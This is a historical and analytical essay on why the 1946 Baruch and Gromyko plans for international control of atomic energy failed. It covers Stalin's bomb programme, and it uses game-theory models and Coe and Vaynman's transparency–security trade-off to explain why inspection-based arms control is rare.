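Suppose both governments had signed the American plan, and it had collapsed just after the Authority finished its survey. Foreign geologists, probably mostly Western because most of the experts were, would have travelled through the Soviet Union and reported how much uranium it had and where. On the way they would have seen railways, factories and the damage from the German invasion. American officials could then have estimated much better how soon to expect a Soviet bomb, and American bomber crews would have had better maps.

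The Americans would have lost much less. The survey would have covered their deposits too, but a country that already had bombs and working plants had little reason to hide its mines. They would also have released some theoretical information, which might have helped a rival a little. They would have kept their bombs and probably built more, since nothing in the plan required them to stop production at that stage.

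If the United States and the Soviet Union had both signed the Gromyko Plan and it had collapsed after three months, the United States would have dismantled its few bombs, while the Soviet Union, which had none, would have given only a promise that nobody could check. American officials had particular reason to fear this. By April 1946 the Army had sent home nearly seven million soldiers, and Vannevar Bush had warned Acheson's committee that the bomb was now the country's main source of military strength, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies.

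But the United States would still have had its plants and experienced engineers, and Soviet delegates later agreed that countries should not destroy the nuclear fuel inside the bombs. Walter Lippmann, who had written for the scientists' book, argued in his column that the Soviet plan suited the United States better militarily than the American one did. He seems right if the agreement had collapsed within a few months, while the Soviet Union was still years from its first test. If it had collapsed after several years, he might have been badly wrong, because a Soviet government working in secret could have had the only bombs in the world.

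The first concessions the two plans required also differed in how easily a country could reverse them. The Americans could have rebuilt a bomb if they still had the fuel, but the Soviet Union could not have made the locations of its uranium secret again once foreign geologists knew them. Each government asked the other to start by giving up what it could least risk losing, and both could have done so in good faith.

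### Wallace's two cards

Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce and a former Vice-President, argued the Soviet side inside Truman's cabinet. In a letter of 23 July 1946 he compared the talks to a card game. He wrote that Moscow's only two cards were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium and thorium. The Americans held the bombs, the factories, the bombers and bases across half the world. Yet they were asking Moscow to show both its cards immediately, and would then decide whether to keep playing.

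In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, Wallace (1946) asked Truman to consider how American conduct looked from abroad. The government was spending $13 billion on its armed forces, still making atomic bombs, and building or planning bombers to carry them. He asked how Americans would feel if Russia had the bomb and they did not, and Russia had air bases within a thousand miles of their coasts. He wanted a treaty with "a definite sequence of events", so that Moscow would know in advance what it would receive and when.

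The Department of Commerce released the letter in September because it expected a leak, and two days later Truman demanded Wallace's resignation. The letter was only part of the quarrel, because Wallace had also attacked Byrnes's policy towards Moscow in a speech. Baruch met Wallace but failed to get a retraction. On 2 October, Baruch told reporters that Wallace had offered either "misinformation or complete distortion", according to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*. Wallace answered that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" attitude had created the deadlock.

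Baruch's objection to Wallace's criticism had some merit. He had told the commission that the Authority's charter should fix the stages, or at least the way of moving from one to the next, so the United States could not simply have learned Moscow's secrets and then decided whether to continue. But he never offered a timetable, and in July Truman had written to him that they must not "throw away our gun" until they were sure nobody else could arm. The UNAEC's majority later proposed that the commission itself should decide when each stage was complete, and the Soviet Union could count on perhaps one other vote there. Wallace may have described the procedure wrongly, but he was right that the Soviet Union would take the early risk and that others would judge when it had ended.

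The delegates had still not resolved this in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed an amendment requiring the destruction of all bombs, finished and unfinished. The American delegate said the real danger was the fuel, which would still have to be controlled after a bomb was taken apart. The Soviet delegate would not discuss control separately from destruction. The delegates tried to write a resolution but could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

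### Whether the veto mattered

Baruch's demand to remove the veto attracted more attention than the stages did. When he first raised sanctions with Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups, every member opposed him. They saw their plan only as a warning system, and Acheson and Lilienthal told Baruch that no plan could give absolute security.

Lippmann made the fullest case against Baruch in a column of 20 June. He wrote that the Soviet Union could not veto the Authority's ordinary work once it had ratified a treaty authorising that work. No treaty, he argued, could deal with a great power breaking it altogether, just as the American Constitution made no provision for a state seceding. The only remedy was war, which a veto could not prevent. Lippmann also thought Baruch's proposal was dangerous for the United States, because other countries could vote it into a war against its will. Wallace told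 Truman that the veto was "irrelevant and should never have been raised", as the Greymouth Evening Star reported in *Wallace Again*.

Baruch had several reasons for opposing a veto over punishment. He told the commission that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that "the bomb does not wait upon debate". He thought it would be a deception to let the public believe in a treaty whose violators could block their own punishment. He knew that earlier treaties renouncing weapons without any means of enforcement had failed. The Soviet Union had also used its veto often in the Security Council's first months, and American officials thought that any violator would most likely be the Soviet Union or one of its allies.

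The argument from speed does not quite work. If the other countries had a year, they would have time for a few weeks of debate and would then act whether or not Moscow vetoed a resolution. If they had only days, even a majority vote might be too slow. The American delegation came close to conceding this in July, in a memorandum on the Authority's relation to the United Nations. The delegation pointed out that Article 51 of the Charter already allowed countries to defend themselves against an armed attack, and suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" to include some of the preparations for one. Under that definition, the Americans could have acted against a violator without asking the Council.

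Lawyers working for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foundation, had drafted a treaty along similar lines. It kept the veto but bound every country to retaliate at once against anyone who used an atomic weapon without the Council's permission. They published it on 17 June, three days after Baruch's speech, too late to affect the American position.

Baruch's better argument for removing the veto on punishment was that a country might be more cautious about cheating if every other member had promised beforehand to punish it. But the Soviet Union had reason to object. Without the veto, any seven of the Security Council's eleven members could lawfully order a war against it, and most members usually voted with the United States. The United States had also insisted on having a veto in 1945, but it could comfortably give up part of it because it did not expect to be outvoted.

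Baruch replied that every treaty takes away a little sovereignty, that countries would accept this one freely, and that it would change the veto only for atomic energy. Gromyko would not accept a change to the veto "in any degree". Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on arms control at the State Department, later concluded that Baruch had let the Soviet Union oppose the plan for the wrong reason. The Soviets could defend the founding bargain of the United Nations and say less about their objection to foreign inspectors.

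### From deadlock to the vote of December 1946

In July Gromyko told a committee of the UNAEC that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The delegates then asked their scientists whether effective control was technically possible. In early October the scientific committee, which had deliberately left politics out, answered that it found nothing in the available facts to suggest that control was impossible. The Soviet representative called the conclusions "hypothetical and conditional", because most of the information came from the United States and he thought it was incomplete. Scientists from rival countries could agree on what inspectors would need to examine, but this did not bring their governments any closer to letting inspectors in.

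The Soviet position did move that autumn. On 28 November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, called in the General Assembly for "special organs of inspection" under the Security Council. Sir Hartley Shawcross, for Britain, welcomed the statement but warned against a "mere sham". On 4 December Molotov said that the veto would apply when the Council set up these bodies and wrote their rules, but that no country could use it to stop an inspection afterwards. He had still not accepted international ownership or punishment without a veto, or said how freely the inspectors could travel. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* notes that Soviet records suggest he and Stalin followed the talks closely without necessarily wanting an agreement.

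Baruch spent little time exploring the new offer. On 5 December he submitted findings for the commission to adopt. In them he called a ban on atomic weapons an essential part of any system, but said that a ban alone could not keep atomic energy peaceful or protect countries that obeyed it (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1946).

On 30 December, the UNAEC approved its report, which followed the American plan on the main points, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Some accounts wrongly place this vote in the Security Council, perhaps because the two bodies had almost the same members. But the UNAEC could only make recommendations, so the Soviet Union did not need to use its veto until the report reached the Council, where it went the next day.

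Baruch left his post on 4 January 1947. In *Letter Accepting Resignation*, Truman called the result of the vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". The countries that voted for the plan were mostly friendly to the United States and had no bombs of their own. The Soviet Union, the only country whose consent could have prevented the arms race that everyone feared, had abstained.

In February 1947 the Soviet Union proposed twelve amendments to the report, one of which would have let the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bechhoefer thought the Americans should have asked what those cases were, since this might have shifted the dispute from the veto to the less sensitive question of the control body's powers. Wu blames Baruch for missing this chance, but Baruch had already resigned. The Security Council sent the question back to the UNAEC in March, and the commission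 did not accept the amendments.

The commission's second report, in September 1947, described inspection in some detail. Inspectors who suspected a hidden plant would sometimes need a warrant, and a national or international court would decide whether they had good enough reason. The Soviet Union would accept only periodic inspections of plants that a country had declared. It opposed stationing inspectors permanently and said almost nothing about hidden plants, which were the main danger. This time it voted against the report, and Poland abstained.

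In May 1948 the commission admitted that it had reached an impasse. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's reports. In the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the vote was not binding. The Assembly kept the discussions going until November 1949, two months after the world learned of the Soviet bomb.

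### Did Washington mean it?

Seventeen days after Baruch offered to give up the bomb, American forces exploded one at Bikini. On 24 July they exploded another under water, which left the target ships too radioactive for crews to live on. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, wrote that the United States wanted to perfect its atomic weapons rather than restrict them. The tests broke no promise, because Baruch had said that the United States would give up its bombs at the end of the process, and until then the government meant to learn what they could do. But the tests could hardly have reassured Soviet officials who were trying to judge whether the United States would ever give up its bombs.

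Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control. If so, Baruch presented a plan his own government expected to fail. The British physicist Patrick Blackett suspected that some of the plan's American supporters had backed it for that reason. After Gromyko's speech, the conservative columnist David Lawrence reported "quite a sigh of relief" in Washington among people who had never wanted to share the secret.

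Lawrence's report also suggests that the offer had some substance. The people it describes would not have been relieved unless they had thought that Moscow might accept and that the United States would then have to carry out the plan. The Hearst newspapers took the plan seriously enough to call it "An Abject Abandonment of U.S. Sovereignty". Baruch and his advisers had been slow to adopt the consultants' scheme, but nothing suggests that their eventual support was insincere. They seem to have hoped that studying the problem would persuade Soviet officials, as it had persuaded them.

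Baruch may have been sincere, Truman doubtful, and parts of Congress and the Army hopeful that Moscow would refuse. The Soviets had to consider all of their intentions, because Baruch had promised the Senate that no agreement would take effect without Congress's approval. Even a sincere offer would have left the Soviet Union waiting for others to decide when America could safely disarm.

The Americans also had a selfish reason to want a deal. An official paper written after the Agreed Declaration, and later published by the State Department, argued that the United States should lead the effort for control while it alone had the bomb, because its advantage "will wane with the passage of time". Anyone who expected a Soviet bomb within a few years therefore had a good reason to negotiate seriously, but General Groves expected it to take about twenty years.

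## Stalin's position, and whether any plan could have succeeded

Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb ten months before Baruch spoke, though General Groves did not know it. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree creating a special committee of nine men under Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the secret police. Two were physicists: Igor Kurchatov, who directed the scientific work, and Bohr's old colleague Pyotr Kapitza. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and ruined the west of the country. David Holloway, who wrote the first comprehensive history of the Soviet project, describes these decisions in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

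### What Moscow already had

Soviet spies had been supplying atomic information since 1941. That October a British agent passed Moscow a secret report in which British physicists concluded that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would make a bomb. Moscow did nothing with it at first, because the German army was approaching the city and Beria suspected a trap. Stalin set up a research project in September 1942, but it stayed small. Holloway estimates that it employed at most about a thousand people in early 1945, and that May Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more for the main laboratory.

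The most valuable information came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos. He told Moscow that plutonium nuclei sometimes split on their own. This was a serious problem for bomb designers, and Soviet physicists had not discovered it because they had no plutonium to test. He also described in detail the type of bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Kurchatov and his chief designer, Yulii Khariton, based the first Soviet bomb on that description, as Holloway wrote in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994).

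The American government published some useful information itself. On 12 August 1945 it released the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Groves had supported publication to justify the project's cost and to mark the limits of what could be made public. He also believed, wrongly, that the report would be of little use to Moscow. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the first edition mentioned the unexpected "poisoning" of the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in which a by-product stifled the chain reaction. Groves cut the passage from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two noticed the omission.

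Espionage therefore reduced the value of what the Americans were offering. Every American plan began with the United States sharing information, and Stalin already had much of it. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Moscow also knew from Fuchs's reports that the United States had only a handful of bombs, nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, far too few to threaten a country as large as the Soviet Union.

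Stalin told the journalist Alexander Werth in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He expected another great war, but not for twenty or thirty years. The scientists had hoped that leaders would see the danger and feel they had to act together at once. Stalin seems to have thought the danger was distant and that he could meet it with a bomb of his own.

Stalin's spies could not supply uranium, and in August 1945 nobody in Moscow knew where the project would get enough of it. Khariton had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in the German town of Neustadt, and Kurchatov thought this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. The 1949 test shocked Washington by coming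 so early, but it was two years later than Kurchatov had first promised.

### Skobeltsyn's letter and the fifth point

On 12 October 1946 Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation to the United Nations, wrote to Molotov and Beria that the delegation was conducting only a "passive defense". He thought its position was weak because it appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. Holloway recounts the letter in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which also discusses secret cables between Stalin and Molotov, who was in New York.

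The letter seems to have had some effect. On 28 October Stalin told the president of the American news agency United Press that he favoured strict international control. The Spectator (1946) welcomed this but found it surprising, because Molotov had consistently rejected the idea. The day before Stalin's statement, Molotov had asked him in *Cable Nos. 97-98* (Molotov, 1946) to approve four points on disarmament for the General Assembly, which included a ban on atomic weapons but no inspection.

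On 7 November, in *Cable No. 198* (Molotov, 1946), Molotov proposed adding a fifth point to the Soviet plan because the American press was "bombarding" the plan for omitting control. The point provided for permanent control under the Security Council, with "special inspection bodies". Molotov gave no other reason for the change and did not discuss what the inspectors would be free to see.

Stalin agreed two days later. In *Incoming Cable No. 2030* (Stalin, 1946) he asked Molotov to separate atomic control, which "can and should be constant", from control of ordinary arms, which should end once countries had disarmed. He also suggested adopting the American proposal on control as an addendum, so that Moscow could call the whole text Russian-American. On 25 November, in *Cable Nos. 423-424* (Molotov, 1946), Molotov sent him wording for two control commissions. He advised leaving out the phrase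 showing that one of them was temporary, because including it would make the Soviet position easier to criticise, and Stalin (1946) agreed.

Holloway thinks the cables show that both men paid careful attention to the Soviet position, but don't show that they wanted an agreement or even thought one was possible. Stalin was already building a bomb, and in the meantime he wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly. It made sense for him to attack the Baruch Plan while offering a coherent alternative, whether or not he expected anyone to accept it.

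Stalin's statement in a secret cable that atomic control should be permanent fits this reading less well, since he had no foreign audience to impress there. He may have meant it. But in November 1946 inspectors enforcing a ban on atomic weapons would have worked mostly in the United States, because the Soviet Union had not yet started even an experimental reactor. Inspectors of ordinary arms, whom Stalin wanted to send home, would have had to count the Red Army.

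The crash programme alone does not show that Stalin would have refused to give up the bomb, because the Americans also went on making bombs while they negotiated, and a government can build a weapon that it is willing to trade away. Gromyko gave more direct evidence forty years later, when he said he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his bombs either. By then Gromyko knew the outcome, and he was guessing at Stalin's intentions. But he had presented the Soviet plan himself, and he had no obvious reason to say later that it could not have succeeded.

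### What Moscow feared from inspectors

Even a Soviet leader who wanted an agreement would have had reason to fear that the inspectors in the American plan might find targets for bombing. In the late 1940s American planners knew so little about the Soviet Union that they had great difficulty choosing places to bomb, so Soviet secrecy was a defence. Some Americans openly linked international control to bombing. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the military analyst George Eliot, who proposed in 1949 that Washington order Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or see its atomic sites bombed. Stalin did not expect an American attack soon, so he was probably thinking of a later war, or of American threats in the meantime.

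Inspectors would also have discovered how little uranium the Soviet Union had. Henry Wallace had called American ignorance of Soviet uranium one of Moscow's two bargaining advantages, and Moscow had to keep its supply secret because it was so small. In 1946 the Authority's surveyors would have learned that the Soviet bomb project depended mainly on ore from Germany and Czechoslovakia. The Americans had already tried to keep uranium out of Soviet hands, and Soviet intelligence knew of two such attempts. At the end of the war, the Americans removed a thousand tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was due to pass to Soviet control, and bombers hit a uranium plant north of Berlin on Groves's orders.

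Stalin's government also depended on controlling what its people heard and what foreigners saw. In late 1945 he nearly dismissed Molotov as his deputy, partly because censors had become more lenient with foreign correspondents in Moscow. The inspectors that Lilienthal's consultants had described would have seen and asked far more than any journalist.

Finally, Moscow expected the control body to take Washington's side. Skobeltsyn wrote in 1946 that any such organisation would be "in reality, probably… American". He also urged his government to stop seeming to oppose verification, but given his view of the control body, he was evidently not advising it to accept the American version.

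### How far the talks were from success

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than were necessary to produce it. They do not think clearer or better-informed policy in Washington would have been enough. They find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans the information they needed without Moscow seeing it as a threat to the Soviet Union's existence. Support was also weak on both sides. Many American officials looked no more than about ten years ahead and were sure they could win an arms race over that period.

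In their view, control might have worked only if circumstances had been radically different:

- The Soviet Union might have accepted a junior position in the world, perhaps under new leaders if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945.
- The two countries might have had fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia.
- They might have been equal in both conventional and atomic forces, which would have made an even bargain easier to find.
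- Their leaders might have looked much further ahead, or feared an arms race much more.
- The United States might have stopped the Soviet programme with a preventive attack or by threats.

A successful attack would have produced a victory rather than an agreement. Stalin's death is the easiest of these changes to imagine, but it might not have helped. Beria, one of the most powerful men around him, ran the bomb project and would have had strong reasons to continue it.

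Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko reach a similar conclusion in their 2008 book on the bomb and the Cold War, but give more weight to espionage. According to Bischof (2010), in *The Nuclear Age*, they argue that the exposure of the Canadian spy ring made it politically impossible for Truman to share atomic secrets. They suspect J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, of leaking the story to stop international control. They also think Washington never meant the Baruch Plan as an offer Moscow might accept, and that Stalin put up only a "semblance of cooperation" by letting the question go to the United Nations, where he had a veto.

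According to Times Higher Education's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2009), Craig and Radchenko believe the most important obstacle was the bomb itself, because neither government could accept even a one percent chance that the other would cheat. They conclude that half measures would have protected nobody and that the real choice was between national sovereignty and international government. Einstein had said much the same, but he saw it as a reason for hope.

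The one percent argument is incomplete, because a country that rejected the treaty for fear that its rival might cheat would then face a rival that was almost certain to arm. Rejecting the treaty makes sense only if the country thought it could live with an armed rival as long as it had bombs too, but could not survive being the only one that had disarmed. Both governments seem to have believed this, but their judgement about deterrence could have been wrong.

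### The case for an earlier approach or a better offer

The best argument that control could have succeeded depends on timing. Until Hiroshima the Soviet project was small, and Stalin had little to give up. He made the project urgent only after the Americans had destroyed two cities with a weapon they had barely mentioned to him. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that for the next ten months Moscow and Washington held no talks about what the bomb meant for them, apart from arranging the United Nations commission in December. Radchenko argues in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?* that Hiroshima made the Cold War "practically inevitable". If so, the chance for control had largely gone before anyone wrote the plans of 1946.

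Henry Stimson had once thought of the bomb as a "master card", but he changed his mind after Hiroshima and joined Dean Acheson in seeking international control of all future atomic weapons. James Chace argued in a 1996 essay, reposted by Omnilogy as *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), that the United States and the Soviet Union "might well have reached an agreement" if Washington had followed their advice.

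The United States could also have made a better offer. In its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, *Pravda* asked why the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process. Truman could have promised to stop production when the treaty took effect, or moved the survey of Soviet uranium to a later stage. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, Washington never considered concessions on the Authority or on the staged approach.

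Stalin already knew about the project, which weakens the argument for an earlier approach. A private word from Roosevelt or Truman could have changed only what he thought of them. Holloway agreed with Bohr when he began his book, but no longer did when he finished it. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case, and might have taken even a friendly disclosure as a threat, since it would have meant that the Americans had something he lacked. Holloway still wishes that Truman had spoken plainly at Potsdam, as the Interim Committee had advised, because this might have done less harm to American-Soviet relations. He does not claim that it would have led to international control.

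Stalin sped up his project only after August 1945, in reaction to the destruction of a city. An earlier conversation would have prevented that reaction only if it had also persuaded the Americans not to use the bomb.

A better offer in 1946 would have resolved the Soviet complaint about stages, but not Soviet fears of inspectors. Congress would still have wanted inspectors who could search for hidden plants, and Stalin would still have wanted to keep them out. He might have signed a treaty that covered only the plants each country declared. The Americans would then have had to take his word about everything else, within a year of learning that his agents had been spying on them in Canada.

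In December 1946 Baruch could have delayed the vote and asked Molotov what the inspectors he was proposing could visit, and whether they could go anywhere without an invitation. The answers would probably have disappointed him, judging by what the Soviet Union proposed in 1947, but asking would have done very little harm. The Americans probably learned less about the Soviet position because they hurried, but it is much less likely that they lost an agreement.

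### One case, seen mostly from Washington

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this history is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They therefore advise readers to learn less from the outcome than from how officials formed their beliefs and responded to one another. One failure is enough to refute the claim that a great enough danger always brings rivals to agree, but it does not show how often rivals would fail, or whether two less hostile governments would have failed. The outcome also depended heavily on Stalin, because he decided Soviet atomic policy and nobody in Moscow could overrule him.

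Historians also know least about Stalin's position, the most important part of the story. If he would have refused every plan, the American mistakes made little difference, but those mistakes are far better documented. When Holloway described his sources in 1994, the most important Soviet collections were still closed, and officials had released only selected papers from them. Published memoirs could be badly misleading. A 1988 volume of recollections about Kurchatov never mentioned Beria, who had been his superior. Colleagues had long admired Kurchatov's scientific intuition, until his reports on stolen American material showed that much of it came from that material. Russia has since released many more documents, and Holloway said in 2018 that they would change some things in his book but not the fundamental story.

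Accounts differ even on what Stalin said in his best-known conversation with Truman about the bomb. Truman remembered Stalin saying at Potsdam that he hoped the Americans would use their new weapon against Japan. Anthony Eden, who was standing nearby, remembered only a "thank you". Stalin's interpreter said that Stalin nodded and did not speak.

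## Why a shared danger did not produce agreement

Stalin's suspicion explains much of the failure to agree, but two governments can fail to agree even if both would prefer a world without atomic bombs. A simple model with two states shows how. Each state must decide whether to build the bomb without knowing what the other will do. The scores below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

### Two states and a bomb

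In the first version, a state scores 4 if both refrain, 3 if it builds alone, 2 if both build, and 0 if it refrains while the other builds. Both states like mutual restraint best, which is roughly what the atomic scientists assumed.

If one state believes the other will refrain with probability p, it can expect 4p from refraining, because it scores 4 if the other also refrains and 0 if it doesn't. It can expect 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from building. Refraining is at least as good as building only when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3. Two governments that each saw a 60 percent chance that the other would refrain would therefore both build, even though both would have preferred that neither did.

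If the weapon is more dangerous, an arms race is more likely to end in disaster, so the score when both states build falls to 1. A state without bombs is also more vulnerable to one that has them, so the score for refraining alone falls to −4. If p is the probability that the other state refrains, the expected score is now 4p − 4(1 − p), or 8p − 4, for refraining and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, for building. The state should refrain only if p is at least 5/6.

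| | First version | More dangerous weapon | Bigger prize for building alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Build alone | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both build | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Refrain alone | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Confidence needed to refrain | 2/3 | 5/6 | No amount is enough |

The extra danger makes agreement 3 points better than an arms race, up from 2. But it also makes trusting a country that cheats 5 points worse than building weapons too, up from 2. The scientists' campaign was mostly about the gain from agreement.

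But danger does not always make agreement harder. If the score for an arms race falls to 1 and the score for refraining alone stays at 0, the threshold drops from 2/3 to 1/2. If both scores fall by one point, the threshold stays at 2/3. The threshold rises only if the danger hurts a cheated state more than it hurts two states in an arms race. If an arms race were just as bad as being the only state without bombs, a state would lose nothing by refraining and would need no trust.

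Many of the scientists thought they faced something close to this last case, because they expected an arms race to end in a war that destroyed everyone's cities. Bernard Brodie thought that fear of retaliation would probably keep the peace. If he was right, a world with two atomic powers would be much more bearable, and a treaty would be harder to get. Much of the argument over whether the bomb would unite nations was therefore about how bad it would be if both sides had it.

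### The prize for building first

First-mover advantage is what a state gains by having a technology before its rivals. In the model, it sets the score for building alone. If that score is 5, rather than 3 as in the first version, building is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Refraining is worth 4p, so it would be the better choice only if p were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. The Franck Report had claimed that only a lack of trust stood in the way of agreement, but in this case even a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would build.

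The political scientist Robert Jervis used both kinds of game to study arms races in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He called the first a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them may leave to chase a rabbit. The version with the bigger prize is a prisoner's dilemma. If two states play it only once, both will build. But each would give up its own ability to build if the other lost that ability too, so a treaty has to remove the opportunity to cheat.

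The United States faced either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma in 1946, depending on how much its officials valued a nuclear monopoly. General Groves expected the monopoly to last about twenty years, and Zaidi and Dafoe find that policymakers thought even a short one would give them power to coerce other countries. The arsenal was far smaller than this belief implied. One military plan of January 1946 named 17 Soviet cities as targets and called for 196 bombs, when the United States had only a handful. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were.

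Stalin's decision was simpler because the Americans had already built the bomb. Unless he expected them to disarm, his p was close to zero, and in every version of the model his better choice was then to build one too, whatever the size of the prize.

The steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. Jervis thought that fear of being cheated did the most to drive this problem, known as the security dilemma. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today may leave a stag hunt to chase a rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. States that can survive a mistake can wait and see. The Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country could safely fall behind for a while. Supporters of the programme thought that if the Russians got one first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

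Officials did sometimes rank outcomes in this way. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither would. The atomic scientists at least made sure that officials in Washington knew mutual restraint was possible.

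*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, however, argues that these games are usually inadequate models of international politics, and that better ones would address how states enforce agreements with no authority above them. This criticism is reasonable, since governments choose more than once and can watch and respond to each other.

### What inspection changes

We can add inspectors to the version in which no amount of trust was enough. Let d be the chance that they catch a secret programme early enough for the other state to build too. If they do, both states score 2, instead of 5 for the cheat and 0 for the intended victim.

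If its rival is refraining, a state that cheats can expect 2d + 5(1 − d), or 5 − 3d, which is less than the 4 it gets by keeping the agreement once d is above 1/3. If d is 80 percent, meaning inspectors miss one cheat in five, a state should refrain even if it sees only a 2/9 chance that its rival will. Without inspection, a state would gain by cheating even if it were certain its rival would refrain.

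In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why governments don't use inspection more often, given how powerful it is. Countries spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often have saved money by agreeing to limit their arms. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete, because a state can always prove that it is keeping an agreement by letting the other side inspect.

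In their model, one state can arm in secret, and its rival can respond with sanctions, an arms race or war. The first state can stay closed, leaving the rival to rely on its own intelligence, or it can admit inspectors. Inspectors make secret arming easier to detect, but they may also help the rival fight, because while looking for forbidden weapons they will also see where the factories are and how good the defences are.

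An agreement must therefore let a rival see enough that secret arming would probably not be worth trying, but not so much that the rival would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off. If one side needs more inspection to be reassured than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

They show that without this trade-off, two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. If inspection were perfect, the rival would see any cheating at once and could respond just as well as if there had never been a deal, so neither side would risk anything by signing. In this model, a large first-mover advantage does not rule out agreement, but it means inspectors have to see more. The result fits 1946 imperfectly because the United States was supposed to dismantle bombs it already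 had, and if the Soviet Union had then cheated, the Americans would have needed time to rebuild them.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. Small items that a state can make quickly, or that look like civilian goods, need more intrusive inspection. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so a ban on making fissile material is easier to check than a ban on turning it into bombs, which could happen at any of a country's military bases. The severity also depends on what else the inspectors would see. A country with a free press and privately owned plants has less to hide than one whose army runs the plants and whose government conceals most of its affairs.

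Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs change the balance much more when the other side has none.

### Iraq, battleships and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three arms races. The first is Iraq's pursuit of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials mostly took this to mean it was hiding weapons. Drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting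 him. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places like these.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that only the trade-off kept Iraq from letting inspectors go wherever they liked. This goes too far, because they also report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which would have given it a second reason to avoid permanent inspection.

Their evidence from the years between the world wars is more convincing. The great powers agreed to limit large warships and relied on spies and newspapers to check compliance, since nobody could build a battleship unnoticed. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where conscripts and civil aircraft factories made cheating easier. France wanted inspectors, but Britain did not, partly because inspections would have revealed its shortages. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously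 low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. American officials worried that inspections would show Japan how weakly they had defended the Philippines. Since the same governments could agree about ships but not aircraft, their general distrust of one another cannot fully explain why they failed to agree.

In the Cold War, both sides described the problem openly. The CIA observed in a 1951 estimate that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal things but would put more American secrets at risk. The Soviet Union made a similar point in a 1959 disarmament proposal about inspectors who arrived before disarmament was complete. Coe and Vaynman's online appendix compares a failed attempt to freeze missile numbers in 1964 with the SALT I agreement of 1972. By 1972, each side could count the other's missile launchers by satellite, without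 sending anyone into the country. The appendix also shows that American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections they would have thought unsafe at home, because they were confident that Moscow would refuse.

These three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so they are important cases. But that figure does not show how much of the spending would have stopped if inspections had posed no security risk. There is also much less evidence from the Soviet side than from the American side.

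### The trade-off in 1946

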